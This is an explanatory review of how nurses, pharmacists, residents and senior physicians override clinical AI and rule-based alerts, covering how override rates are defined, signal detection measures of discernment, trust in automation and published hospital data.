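# How clinicians of different roles and experience override clinical AI alerts

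## What a clinical AI alert is and what counts as overriding it

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or recommendations, usually inside the electronic health record. Hospitals use it to catch sepsis (organ damage caused by a harmful reaction to infection), sudden deterioration, dangerous prescriptions and triage errors. An override is a recorded decision to dismiss an alert or act against its recommendation. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of rule-based medication alerts, with data from 2000 to 2017, and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The range is wide partly because the alerts and hospitals differ, and partly because researchers count overrides differently. Comparing nurses with pharmacists, or trainees with senior physicians,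 therefore requires knowing what the software does and what each logged click means.

### From patient data to a recorded answer

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a sepsis model called COMPOSER, which the University of California San Diego ran in two emergency departments from December 2022 to April 2023. Once an hour, software pulled every patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications from the record and passed them to COMPOSER, a neural network. COMPOSER returned a score for the risk that sepsis would begin within the next four hours. If a patient's data differed too much from the training data, COMPOSER marked the case as indeterminate to reduce false alarms.

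A score becomes an alert only when it passes a threshold that people choose. The San Diego team set theirs so that the model would catch 80% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Earlier work had found that 20.1% of alerts were correct at that setting, a measure called positive predictive value (PPV), so about four in five alerts would be false.

When a score passed the threshold, the software wrote the score and the main factors behind it to a flowsheet in the patient's record, and an alert appeared when a nurse opened the chart. The nurse could choose "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately". If the nurse left the chart without choosing, the software logged "no acknowledgement", which happened with about 5.9% of alerts. The software blocked new alerts for 8 hours after "no infection suspected" and for 12 hours after either of the other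 choices.

Hospitals that buy the same product can need very different alert thresholds. Epic, a large US vendor of health records, sells a sepsis model that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version at four US health systems with data from August 2023 to March 2025. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare a threshold of 37. At that sensitivity, positive predictive value (PPV) ranged from 13% to 26% across the four systems.

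PPV stays low largely because sepsis is uncommon. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), tested the same Epic model at three Boston-area hospitals between August and October 2024, in silent mode, meaning that clinicians did not see the scores. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays, or about 33 in every 1,000. The model flagged 62% of those 33, or about 20, and 12.4% of the 967 stays without sepsis, or about 120. About 20 of the 140 flags were therefore correct, a PPV of roughly 14.5%.

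That figure is based on one prediction per stay. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues found a similar drop, to between 2% and 4%, when they judged each prediction over the following four hours. Lockouts reduce repeat alerts, but in a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, silencing the model for eight hours after each alert left it barely better than chance at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. This was probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

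### Rules, models and the form of the display

A rule-based alert fires when a fixed condition is met, such as a listed interaction between two drugs. A machine-learning alert fires when a model trained on patient data estimates a risk above a set threshold. One community hospital in the northeastern United States has used both for sepsis. Its older alert fired when a patient met at least two criteria for a body-wide inflammatory response (fixed limits on signs such as temperature and heart rate) plus one criterion for organ dysfunction. The replacement, TREWS, was trained on five years of records from three hospitals, and no single limit of that kind explains any of its alerts.

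The distinction may not matter much to users. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at that hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All of them preferred TREWS to the old pop-up, but most could not explain how its logic differed, and some assumed that it too checked values against fixed limits. A clinician who overrides a machine-learning alert may therefore have no opinion about machine learning. Some rule-based alerts also look like machine learning because they use a risk score. The National Early Warning Score, for example, adds up points for vital signs from a fixed table.

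A warning from either kind of trigger can take any of several forms. An interruptive alert blocks the user's work until they respond. A passive display shows the information on the screen without interrupting them. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) also lists ranked worklists, links to ready-made sets of orders, and messages to a team.

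How an alert is displayed determines what its log can contain. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which 15 primary care clinics used from February 2021 to February 2022. It was a "hard stop", meaning that a physician who opened the chart had to accept the alert, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. The log therefore contains a response for every firing, along with comments such as "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA, or Best Practice Advisory, is Epic's name for an alert). *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) describes medication alerts in a Seoul emergency department, using data from August 2019 to June 2020. These were also rule-based, but they appeared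 as passive lines of text that physicians never had to answer. Researchers could see whether an order changed after the text appeared, but not why, or whether anyone had read it.

### Seven responses and the rates they produce

Studies often sort responses into "accepted" and "overridden". At least seven different things can happen.

| Response | Typical trace in the log | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
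| Not opened | A firing with no answer, or nothing | Whether anyone saw the alert |
| Acknowledged | A click or a time stamp | Whether anyone acted on it |
| Deferred | "Remind me next visit", or a pause | What the clinician decided later |
| Dismissed | The alert closed without a clinical reason | Whether the clinician disagreed, was busy or already knew |
| Disagreed with | A reason such as "no infection suspected" | Whether the clinician was right |
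| Accepted without action | "Accept", but no signed order | Whether the clinician forgot or had second thoughts |
| Accepted with action | A signed order or a treatment given | Whether the clinician would have done it anyway |

An acknowledgement records only that someone saw the alert. In COMPOSER's log, the override rate depends heavily on how overrides are defined. If only unanswered alerts count, nurses overrode 5.9%. If all alerts where the nurse didn't choose to notify a physician count, the rate is about 45%, since nurses chose to notify in roughly 55% of cases. That larger group includes nurses who reported that sepsis treatment was already under way and so clearly agreed with the alert.

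The override rate for the kidney disease alert varies even more widely, from 6.5% to about 91%, depending on what counts as an override. Physicians chose an override reason in 742 of 1,243 firings (59.6%) and deferred another 182 (14.6%), for a combined 74.3%. But in 661 of the 742 overrides, they chose a reason that indicated a later step: repeating the blood pressure measurement, reviewing the chart, talking to the patient or ordering a different dose. The remaining 81 overrides, 6.5% of all firings, fell under "other". Physicians placed the recommended blood test from within the alert in 28.2% of firings and signed 32.5% of those orders, so only about 9% of firings led to a signed test by that route. Counting all other firings as overrides gives a rate of about 91%.

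Even the strict count can miss an alert's influence on orders placed outside it. Physicians who received the alert signed orders in line with its advice more often than colleagues in the usual-care arm of the trial (49.9% against 34.6%), which Samal and colleagues take as a sign of this influence. Accepted orders can also be mistakes. In four cases, a patient told the physician about a medication order that the physician appears to have signed by mistake. One of these patients had found losartan, a blood pressure drug they had never taken, on a visit summary.

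Other researchers define overrides differently. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, which covers prompts about preventive care and chronic disease, counts a response only if the clinician took substantive action, such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis. Acknowledging, deferring or dismissing the prompt does not count. In the medication studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, "will monitor" was among the most common reasons for an override, even though a physician who prescribes the drug and watches for the side effect has taken the warning seriously. Many such overrides are considered appropriate, meaning that reviewers or the patient's later course showed the decision was right. Across those studies, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

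The measured override rate also depends on how long researchers follow an order. Park and colleagues sampled 382 alerts, of which the log classed 200 as overridden. They read the charts and counted an alert as overridden if the physician had withdrawn the order but prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. This raised the total from 200 to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides by that definition. The override rate was 92.9%, compared with 61.9% in their earlier study, which used only log data. The definition does not explain the whole gap, because for the later study they had deliberately picked alerts that physicians often overrode, and the hospital had changed its drug database between the two studies.

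The override rate also depends on how a study counts repeated alerts. If a physician closes the same warning nine times and acts on it the tenth, the override rate is 90% per alert and zero per patient. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system*, a study of medication alerts in an emergency department, therefore merges successive alerts for the same patient, drug and doctor into a single order. If a study does not state its counting rule, its override rate is hard to compare with others.

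### Who receives the alert and what they may do

In San Diego, the sepsis alert went to nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and might not open the right chart in time. The strongest response nurses could select was to notify a physician. TREWS shows everyone the same page, but the available actions depend on the user's role. Nurses have an assessment section. "Providers" can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it, and only they can place orders. In the US, the term covers physicians and advanced practice providers (nurse practitioners and physician assistants), whose authority to prescribe varies by state.

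The same click can have different consequences depending on the clinician's role. A physician who dismisses a sepsis alert has made a decision about treatment. A nurse who selects "no infection suspected" has decided not to call anyone, and the physician may never learn about the alert. A nurse who does call has accepted the alert, even if the physician then orders nothing.

Trainees, called residents in the United States, write many of a hospital's orders, so they see many of its medication alerts. They work under a senior physician, and a resident who overrides an interaction warning may be following a plan the senior physician made on the ward round, but the log will usually list the override under the resident. Pharmacists typically see a prescription after the prescriber has entered it, so a pharmacist who overrides an alert is letting through an order that someone else chose. Pharmacists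 can also query the order or ask for a change, and some hospitals let them adjust certain orders under an agreed protocol. Pharmacy teams may also work from lists instead of pop-ups. Amusa and colleagues describe a list that ranks patients by their risk of an adverse drug event.

Local law and staffing shift these boundaries. South Korean law reserves prescribing for physicians, with few exceptions, so the Seoul figures describe physicians only. In *Effect of knowledgebase transition*, nurses gave the final confirmation for as-needed medication but received no medication alerts, and the analysis excludes those orders. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes the "Sepsis Watch nurse", a job Duke University created around the alerts when its hospital introduced a machine-learning sepsis system. These arrangements also give each group different patients and different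 alerts (a different case mix), which is one reason a raw override rate does not measure trust.

### Misuse, disuse and related terms

Much of the vocabulary for judging these responses comes from general research on automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley separated four ways in which people deal with automated systems. Use is the voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. False alarms commonly cause it, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the condition is. The Epic model's 120 false flags in 1,000 hospital stays are an example of this problem. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result. An alert that stops a physician from starting a visit is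 arguably a mild case.

For clinical alerts, over-reliance means following alerts more than their accuracy warrants. Disuse means dismissing alerts regardless of their content, so a physician who considers each warning and rejects 95% of them is not showing disuse. Misuse covers over-reliance and any use of an alert by people, on patients or for purposes other than those intended, such as using an adult sepsis model to rule out sepsis in a child. Calibrated trust means relying on an alert as much as its accuracy warrants. Discernment is how well a user separates correct alerts from false ones, not how often the user overrides alerts.

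Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It is one cause of over-reliance, and it can also occur when a clinician takes the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts after many irrelevant or repeated ones. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) object that researchers blame it for high override rates without defining it well, and they distinguish two possible mechanisms. In cognitive overload, clinicians have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through. In desensitization, they respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it so often. Fatigue from one kind of alert may also spread to others, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy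 Checking*. Because alert fatigue is a decline over time, a high override rate at a single moment cannot establish it.

Regulators use "misuse" in another sense. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from predictable human behavior or interaction with other systems. The developer of a high-risk system has to consider such use when assessing risks, before clinicians start using the product. Over-reliance in Parasuraman and Riley's sense doesn't fit this definition well, because it can occur while a clinician uses an alert for its intended purpose and exactly as the label describes. Habitual dismissal fits even less well, because a clinician who closes every alert unread is hardly using the system for another purpose.

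## What an override rate can and cannot measure

A clinician who closes most alerts unread can have the same override rate as one who considers every alert and rejects most of them. The rate depends on three quantities: the share of alerts that are correct, the share of false alerts the clinician dismisses, and the share of correct alerts the clinician dismisses. If a study comparing nurses with pharmacists, or residents with senior physicians, gives only the override rate, readers cannot tell which of the three differs between the groups.

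### The arithmetic of the rate

Let s be the share of false alerts that a group overrides and m the share of correct alerts that it overrides. Correct alerts make up a share of all alerts equal to the PPV, and false alerts make up the rest, so:

override rate = (1 − PPV) × s + PPV × m

Suppose a group of clinicians overrides 90% of false alerts and 10% of correct ones. If 10% of its alerts are correct (a PPV of 10%), its override rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A second group overrides false and correct alerts at the same rates as the first, but its alerts have a PPV of 40%, so its override rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the difference in PPV. A third group, also with a PPV of 40%, dismisses 58% of its alerts at random, so it has the same override rate as the second group even though it cannot tell correct alerts from false ones.

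| Group | PPV | s | m | Override rate | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning users, poor alerts | 10% | 90% | 10% | 82% | 99% |
| Discerning users, better alerts | 40% | 90% | 10% | 58% | 93% |
| Random dismissal, better alerts | 40% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 60% |

Many other combinations of dismissed false and correct alerts also give an override rate of 58%. With a PPV of 40%, a group could dismiss 97% of false alerts and no correct ones, or 30% of false alerts and every correct one. Knowing the PPV narrows the possibilities, but it isn't enough to work out what share of each kind of alert the group dismissed.

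A high share of appropriate overrides is weak evidence of skill, as the last column of the table shows. Someone who dismisses alerts at random is right whenever the alert is false, so their share of appropriate overrides equals 1 − PPV. With a PPV of 10%, 90% of their overrides would be appropriate.

To find m, researchers must also check the alerts that clinicians accepted, and few do. McCoy, Waitman and colleagues noted in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts* (2011) that few studies had measured both whether alerts were appropriate and how clinicians responded. McCoy, Thomas and colleagues still found in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* (2015) that most studies had looked only at appropriate or justifiable overrides.

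Park and colleagues did check both, for passive, rule-based medication alerts in Seoul (data from August 2019 to June 2020). Their reviewers judged 28 of 382 alerts clinically relevant, a PPV of 7.3%. Physicians overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts (s = 96%) and 15 of the 28 relevant ones (m = 54%). With these figures, the formula gives the observed override rate of 92.9%.

If the physicians had accepted all 28 relevant alerts, the rate would have been 89%, and if they had overridden all 28, it would have been 96%. Their responses to relevant alerts could therefore change the rate by only about seven percentage points. The low PPV also makes m hard to estimate. With only 28 relevant alerts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 70%. Because of how Park and colleagues chose their sample, neither figure describes the whole hospital.

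### Discernment and the readiness to dismiss

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons for a high override rate. Each alert gives the clinician an impression of how strong the case for acting is. Correct alerts produce stronger impressions on average than incorrect ones, but the two ranges overlap. The clinician acts when the impression passes some cutoff and otherwise overrides the alert.

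The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is written d′. The theory calls it sensitivity, which has nothing to do with the share of sepsis cases a model catches. For alerts it measures discernment. The position of the cutoff is the criterion, c, and a higher criterion means a greater readiness to dismiss. Both follow from s and m:

d′ = z(s) − z(m)

c = ½ × [z(s) + z(m)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Both discerning groups in the example have a d′ of 2.56 and a c of zero, so even the one that overrides 82% of its alerts has no general leaning towards dismissal. The group that dismisses at random has a d′ of zero and a c of 0.2. The Seoul figures give a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of about 0.9, so those physicians had some discernment but also leaned towards dismissal.

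That estimate of discernment depends on how Park and colleagues defined an override. In the log alone, physicians showed almost no discernment, because reviewers judged 7% of logged overrides and 7.7% of logged acceptances relevant. A larger difference appeared only after the reviewers counted repeat orders as overrides.

A change in the criterion moves s and m together. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* explains that a doctor who demands stronger evidence before making a cancer referral will make fewer needless referrals but also miss more patients who need one. A hospital that simply tells staff to override less should therefore expect them to act on more correct alerts and more false ones. *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage* applies the same distinction to physicians who do not transfer injured patients as guidelines advise.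 Some may fail to recognize a severe injury, while others recognize it but set a high threshold for transfer.

Expertise should mainly affect discernment. An experienced nurse may know that a patient's fast heart rate followed a walk to the bathroom, which helps the nurse tell a false sepsis alert from a correct one. Trust mainly affects the criterion, because it changes how much further evidence a clinician wants before acting but adds no information about the patient. Distrust can also reduce discernment, because a clinician who stops reading an alert loses any information it contained. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that features of the task, the system and the person may affect both discernment and the criterion.

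The evidence for the claim about expertise is mixed. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to ten datasets from studies published between 2019 and 2024. In each, people received AI advice on single cases, including skin lesions and colonoscopy images. In the five datasets where the same people also worked without advice, Berger and colleagues expected weaker performers to gain more from taking more advice, but found no systematic differences between high and low performers. Being good at a task may not make someone good at judging advice about it. However, the study ranked people by accuracy within each dataset, not by seniority, and none of the tasks involved alerts on a ward.

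Across all ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong and 66% of those where it was right, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. The advice was right in roughly three-fifths of the disagreements, so the overall override rate was about 71%. That is well below the 93% in Seoul, although discernment was much weaker. The tasks differ too much to rank the two groups, but the contrast shows that a lower override rate does not by itself indicate better discernment.

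Discernment can also vary with the accuracy of the advice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that people were best at detecting cancer when the computer's prompts were correct, worse with no prompts and worst when the prompts were incorrect. A group's d′ therefore depends partly on the software it uses.

### When dismissing more alerts makes sense

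The worked example keeps s and m fixed as PPV changes, but a sensible user would adjust them. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best cutoff. Applied to an alert, it is:

best cutoff = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (cost of acting on a false alert ÷ cost of ignoring a correct one)

The cutoff is a likelihood ratio. If it is 6, for example, the clinician should act only when the other evidence is at least six times as likely in a patient with the condition as in one without it.

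Suppose ignoring a correct alert is 1.5 times as harmful as acting on a false one. With a PPV of 40%, the best cutoff is 1, which corresponds to a c of zero and the 58% override rate in the example. With a PPV of 10%, the best cutoff rises to 6. A group with the same discernment should then dismiss about 98% of false alerts and 28% of correct ones, for an override rate of 91%. Its trust is calibrated even though it dismisses a larger share of correct alerts than before. For sepsis, ignoring a correct alert is probably far more than 1.5 times as harmful as an unnecessary check, which would lower the best cutoff again.

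*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure individual responses to advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, even a clinician with the best possible cutoff for accepting alerts shows some of both, because no one can separate correct alerts from false ones perfectly. To judge whether a group of clinicians follows alerts more than the alerts' accuracy warrants, a study must compare the group's cutoff with the best one available to it.

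### Kinds of trust, and trust in silence

Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Zhang and colleagues, in a study of self-driving vehicles, link it to factors such as culture, age and gender. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and risk. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, add that trust in automation may vary by field, which earlier models had barely considered. Learned trust comes from experience with the system.

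Each layer of trust should leave a different pattern in override records. A nurse with low dispositional trust would dismiss more alerts of every kind than colleagues in the same job. If situational trust matters, the same nurse would respond differently on quiet and busy shifts. Learned trust would appear as a gradual change in overrides after a hospital introduces a new alert or improves an old one. A single rate for "senior physicians" mixes all three patterns, and many senior physicians formed their habits with alerts that their hospital has since replaced.

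Even a good measure of trust would not predict overrides reliably. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016), a review of experiments with automated systems, describes people who said they trusted a system highly but chose to work without it. Others reported low trust but used a poor system anyway, especially under a heavy workload. Drnec and colleagues therefore prefer to study behavior directly, using two terms from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting on a warning when it appears, and reliance is treating its absence as a sign that all is well.

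Override rates measure only compliance with alerts, so they don't measure how much clinicians rely on a model when it raises no flag. In the earlier figures from Tuttle and colleagues for Epic's sepsis model (August to October 2024), about 860 of every 1,000 hospital stays had no flag, and about 13 of those were sepsis cases the model missed. The risk of sepsis was therefore about 1.5% in unflagged stays, compared with 3.3% overall. A physician could override nine flags in ten and still depend heavily on the model by examining unflagged patients less carefully, and the override log would not show it.

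The two behaviors also respond to different errors. According to Drnec and colleagues, false alarms weaken compliance, while missed events weaken reliance because people start checking for themselves. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that drivers in several simulator studies complied with collision warnings about equally often despite different false alarm rates.

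Researchers can measure trust in both senses by how far a person's cutoff moves between an alarm and silence. Douer and Meyer did this with 60 students, who judged whether rectangles came from a longer or shorter set while a red or green square showed a computer's verdict. Students who were good at the task gave a weak aid almost exactly the small weight it warranted. Students who were poor at it underused an accurate aid, moving their cutoff by only 2.0 standard deviations when they should have moved it by 3.9. If clinicians behave similarly, a senior physician may have calibrated trust despite giving an alert little weight, and a novice may give it more weight but still too little.

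### How reviewers decide whether an override was right

Estimating s and m requires knowing which alerts were correct, which researchers usually determine by chart review. In the studies of rule-based medication alerts that Poly and colleagues reviewed (data from 2000 to 2017), teams drew up criteria from guidelines, published research and clinical experience. Reviewers then compared the physician's stated reason with the patient's chart. The reviewers often agreed closely, with kappa values (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.79 and 0.97.

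High agreement shows that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria may be wrong. Reviewers in three studies of drug interaction alerts, with data from 2009 to 2011, judged 12%, 68% and 84% of overrides appropriate. Some of that gap comes from different patients, since one study covered outpatients and another covered intensive care, but each team also set its own criteria. Reviewers are also less consistent when the log contains no override reasons. In Seoul, where it contained none, kappa was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the response was appropriate.

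The reviewers' profession may matter too. Pharmacists alone rated the overrides in six of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. If pharmacists apply stricter standards to drug interactions than prescribers do, comparing the two roles will make prescribers look worse. Reviewers may also know what happened to the patient afterwards. Charts often omit the phone call or bedside examination that justified a decision.

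The other main method is to check what happened to the patient afterwards. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm from drugs this way. Serious harm is rare, so a small study may find none, and whether a patient is harmed does not always reflect whether the decision was reasonable.

Responding to an alert can also change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose there are 1,000 sepsis alerts, of which 100 are correct. Clinicians act on 90 of the correct ones, and early treatment stops 30 of those patients from developing recognizable sepsis. Anyone judging by outcome will count those 30 alerts as false. Only 70 alerts now look correct, and the clinicians overrode 10 of them, so m appears to be 14% instead of 10%. Apparent s falls from 90% to 87% and apparent d′ from 2.56 to about 2.2, so effective treatment makes the clinicians look less able to tell correct alerts from false ones. The bias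 will be larger for physicians, who can start treatment at once, than for nurses whose calls go unanswered.

A clinician who accepts an alert may order tests that find an infection no one would otherwise have recorded, which makes the alert look correct. Some alerts can be checked without relying on how the clinician responded. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records that a patient has tolerated a drug as evidence that an allergy alert is false. This works only for patients with such a record.

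### Obstacles to comparing groups

Case mix can create a gap in override rates between groups that use the same software. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a laboratory alarm with a PPV of 90% in a task where half of the products were faulty. The alarm catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound products. An equally accurate sepsis alarm would have a PPV of 50% on a ward where 10% of patients had sepsis, and about 23% on a ward where 3.3% did. Nurses who override 90% of false alerts and 10% of correct ones would override 50% of all alerts on the first ward and 71% on the second.

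One study in the review by Poly and colleagues, using data from 2009 to 2013, found that physicians overrode 94% of drug interaction alerts in an emergency department and 57% on general wards. If residents spend more time in the emergency department than senior physicians do, part of that gap will appear as an effect of seniority. Sittig, Krall and colleagues (*A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*, 2006) surveyed primary care physicians and grouped the possible influences on acceptance into patients, physicians, the type of decision support and the environment. A comparison between roles is meant to isolate the influence of the physician, but the other three vary too.

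Shifts cause a similar problem. Residents and junior nurses may work more nights, when fewer colleagues are available to ask and some tests take longer. The night team may also receive repeats of alerts that the day team already considered and dismissed. If a study counts every firing, the role on duty for the repeats will have the higher override rate.

A few users can also dominate a group's total. Suppose one of ten residents receives 500 of the group's 1,000 alerts and overrides 95% of them, while the other nine each override 60%. The group overrides 77.5% of its alerts, but the average of the residents' individual rates is 63.5%, which is closer to how a typical resident behaves.

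Uneven use also makes results look more certain than they are, because responses by the same person tend to be similar. If 50 clinicians each answer 20 alerts and the correlation between one person's responses is 0.2, the 1,000 responses carry about as much information as 208 independent ones. A test that treats them as 1,000 independent decisions can easily show a difference between nurses and physicians that is due only to a few individuals.

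### What statistical models can repair

Adjustment compares responses to similar alerts about similar patients. A regression can include the type of alert, the severity of illness, the ward, the time of day and whether the alert is a repeat. It can also account for workload. For example, *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* excluded administrative and research alerts from its measure of responses but counted them among the alerts a clinician faced during a visit.

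Multilevel models account for repeated responses from the same clinician by grouping alerts within clinicians, and clinicians within roles or wards. They estimate a separate override rate for each clinician and pull the estimates for those with few alerts towards the group average, so a resident who dismissed all three of their alerts would get an estimate below 100%. This matters especially if a hospital wants to identify clinicians with unusual override rates.

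The same kind of model can estimate discernment if researchers know which alerts were correct. *Overcoming pain thresholds with multilevel models* describes the approach for pain tests, where researchers mix real stimuli with empty trials and model each response. For alerts, the basic equation is:

z(probability of override) = c − d′ × x

Here x is +½ for a correct alert and −½ for a false one. Each clinician can have their own c and d′, and each role its own averages. Shift, workload and repeat alerts can change c, and also d′ if tired clinicians become worse at telling correct alerts from false ones. Override records alone don't show whether each alert was correct, so x is unknown and the model can estimate a general tendency to dismiss alerts but not discernment.

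Adjustment also fails if the record omits something important, such as how ill the patient looked, or if researchers adjust for something that the clinician's response to the alert changed, such as a later transfer to intensive care. It also can't compare roles when only one of them received the alert. In San Diego, only nurses received the COMPOSER alert, so no model of those records can estimate how physicians would have responded to it.

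## Hospital records of rule-based medication alerts

Most evidence on override rates by role comes from prescription alerts. The main studies use data from 2009 to 2017, and all of their alerts were rule-based and used no machine learning.

Some of this evidence may also apply to machine-learning alerts. Clinicians who receive many irrelevant or repeated warnings may respond less, whatever triggers the warnings, and the buttons on any alert limit what its log can record. The ranking of roles is less likely to apply. A drug alert warns against an order the clinician has just chosen, whereas a sepsis alert reports a risk the clinician may not have considered. Prescribers can also learn that one rule is nearly always wrong and dismiss its alerts immediately, which is harder with a score that combines many measurements.

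### Override rates by type of alert

Poly and colleagues reviewed studies with data from 2000 to 2017. In those studies, both the override rate and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate varied by alert type.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
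| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

At Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, clinicians accepted 10% of allergy warnings and only 1.3% of interaction warnings, according to *Factors associated with medication warning acceptance for hospitalized adults* (2015). A role that receives mostly allergy alerts may therefore look more compliant than one that receives mostly interaction alerts.

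### Residents and senior physicians

The clearest gradient by seniority comes from an emergency department in Seoul. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) analyzed 102,887 alerts that 611 physicians received there between July 2016 and December 2017. Residents overrode 64.2% of their alerts, fellows 61.1% and faculty 55.9%. After adjustment for specialty, the patient's severity of illness and main complaint, alert type and drug type, faculty still had lower odds of overriding an alert than residents (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.81). If residents override 64.2% of alerts, that ratio corresponds to about 57% for faculty, so the adjustment barely narrowed the gap.

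The faculty figure is based on only about 17 alerts for each of the 100 faculty, compared with about 260 for each of the 357 residents. Responses from the same physician tend to be alike, and the regression did not account for this, so its confidence interval is probably too narrow.

The alerts were also lines of text that physicians did not have to answer. An algorithm counted an override when a physician completed the order without making the relevant change. It agreed with two clinicians in 95% of a sample, but it could miss overrides by physicians who withdrew an order and entered it again later. Park and colleagues found many such repeat orders in a Seoul emergency department with the same kind of display. If residents and faculty differ in how often they re-enter orders, the true gap between their override rates could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

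Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied the whole hospital over the same 18 months, so their results are not independent confirmation. The 993 doctors in their data overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts. The regression by seniority measured how much each doctor's override rate rose, not how high it was. On average, the rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise was 0.92 points smaller among trainees than among faculty before adjustment, but 0.19 points larger after adjustment for specialty, alert volume and the variety of drugs prescribed.

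Neither difference is convincing. Individual doctors' changes had a standard deviation of 8.3 points, so a comparison of about 370 faculty with 450 trainees should have a margin of error of roughly 1.1 points. The published interval for the adjusted difference runs only from 0.17 to 0.22, which suggests that the analysis treated alerts rather than doctors as independent observations. The study also excluded any doctor who had a month without medication orders, probably including many trainees on rotation.

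The Bayview study covers more roles than any of the others. It includes 40,391 warnings from October 2009 to April 2010, for adult patients outside intensive care. Each was the only warning on its order, and the clinician had to either override it or erase or replace the order. Clinicians accepted 4% of the warnings. The table's second column shows the number of warnings per person in each role. The last column compares each group's odds of accepting a warning with those of residents, after adjustment for the patient, the ward, the drug and the type of warning.

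| Role | Warnings per person | Accepted | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 91 | 3.1% | 1 (reference) |
| Fellow | 34 | 3.7% | 1.41 (0.98–2.03) |
| Hospitalist in internal medicine | 163 | 3.1% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| Other attending physician | 33 | 6.8% | 1.83 (1.54–2.18) |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 109 | 4.9% | 1.63 (1.42–1.88) |
| Nurse | 6 | 6.7% | 1.92 (1.44–2.57) |
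| Medical student | 12 | 6.4% | 1.17 (0.70–1.95) |
| Pharmacist | 4 | 9.5% | 3.08 (0.67–14.03) |

Residents overrode about 97% of warnings, and most attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge of patients' care) overrode about 93%. But hospitalists, who are attendings specializing in hospital patients, overrode warnings as often as residents did, which suggests that seniority alone does not make physicians more receptive. Hospitalists received far more warnings than any other group, which may have made them less receptive.

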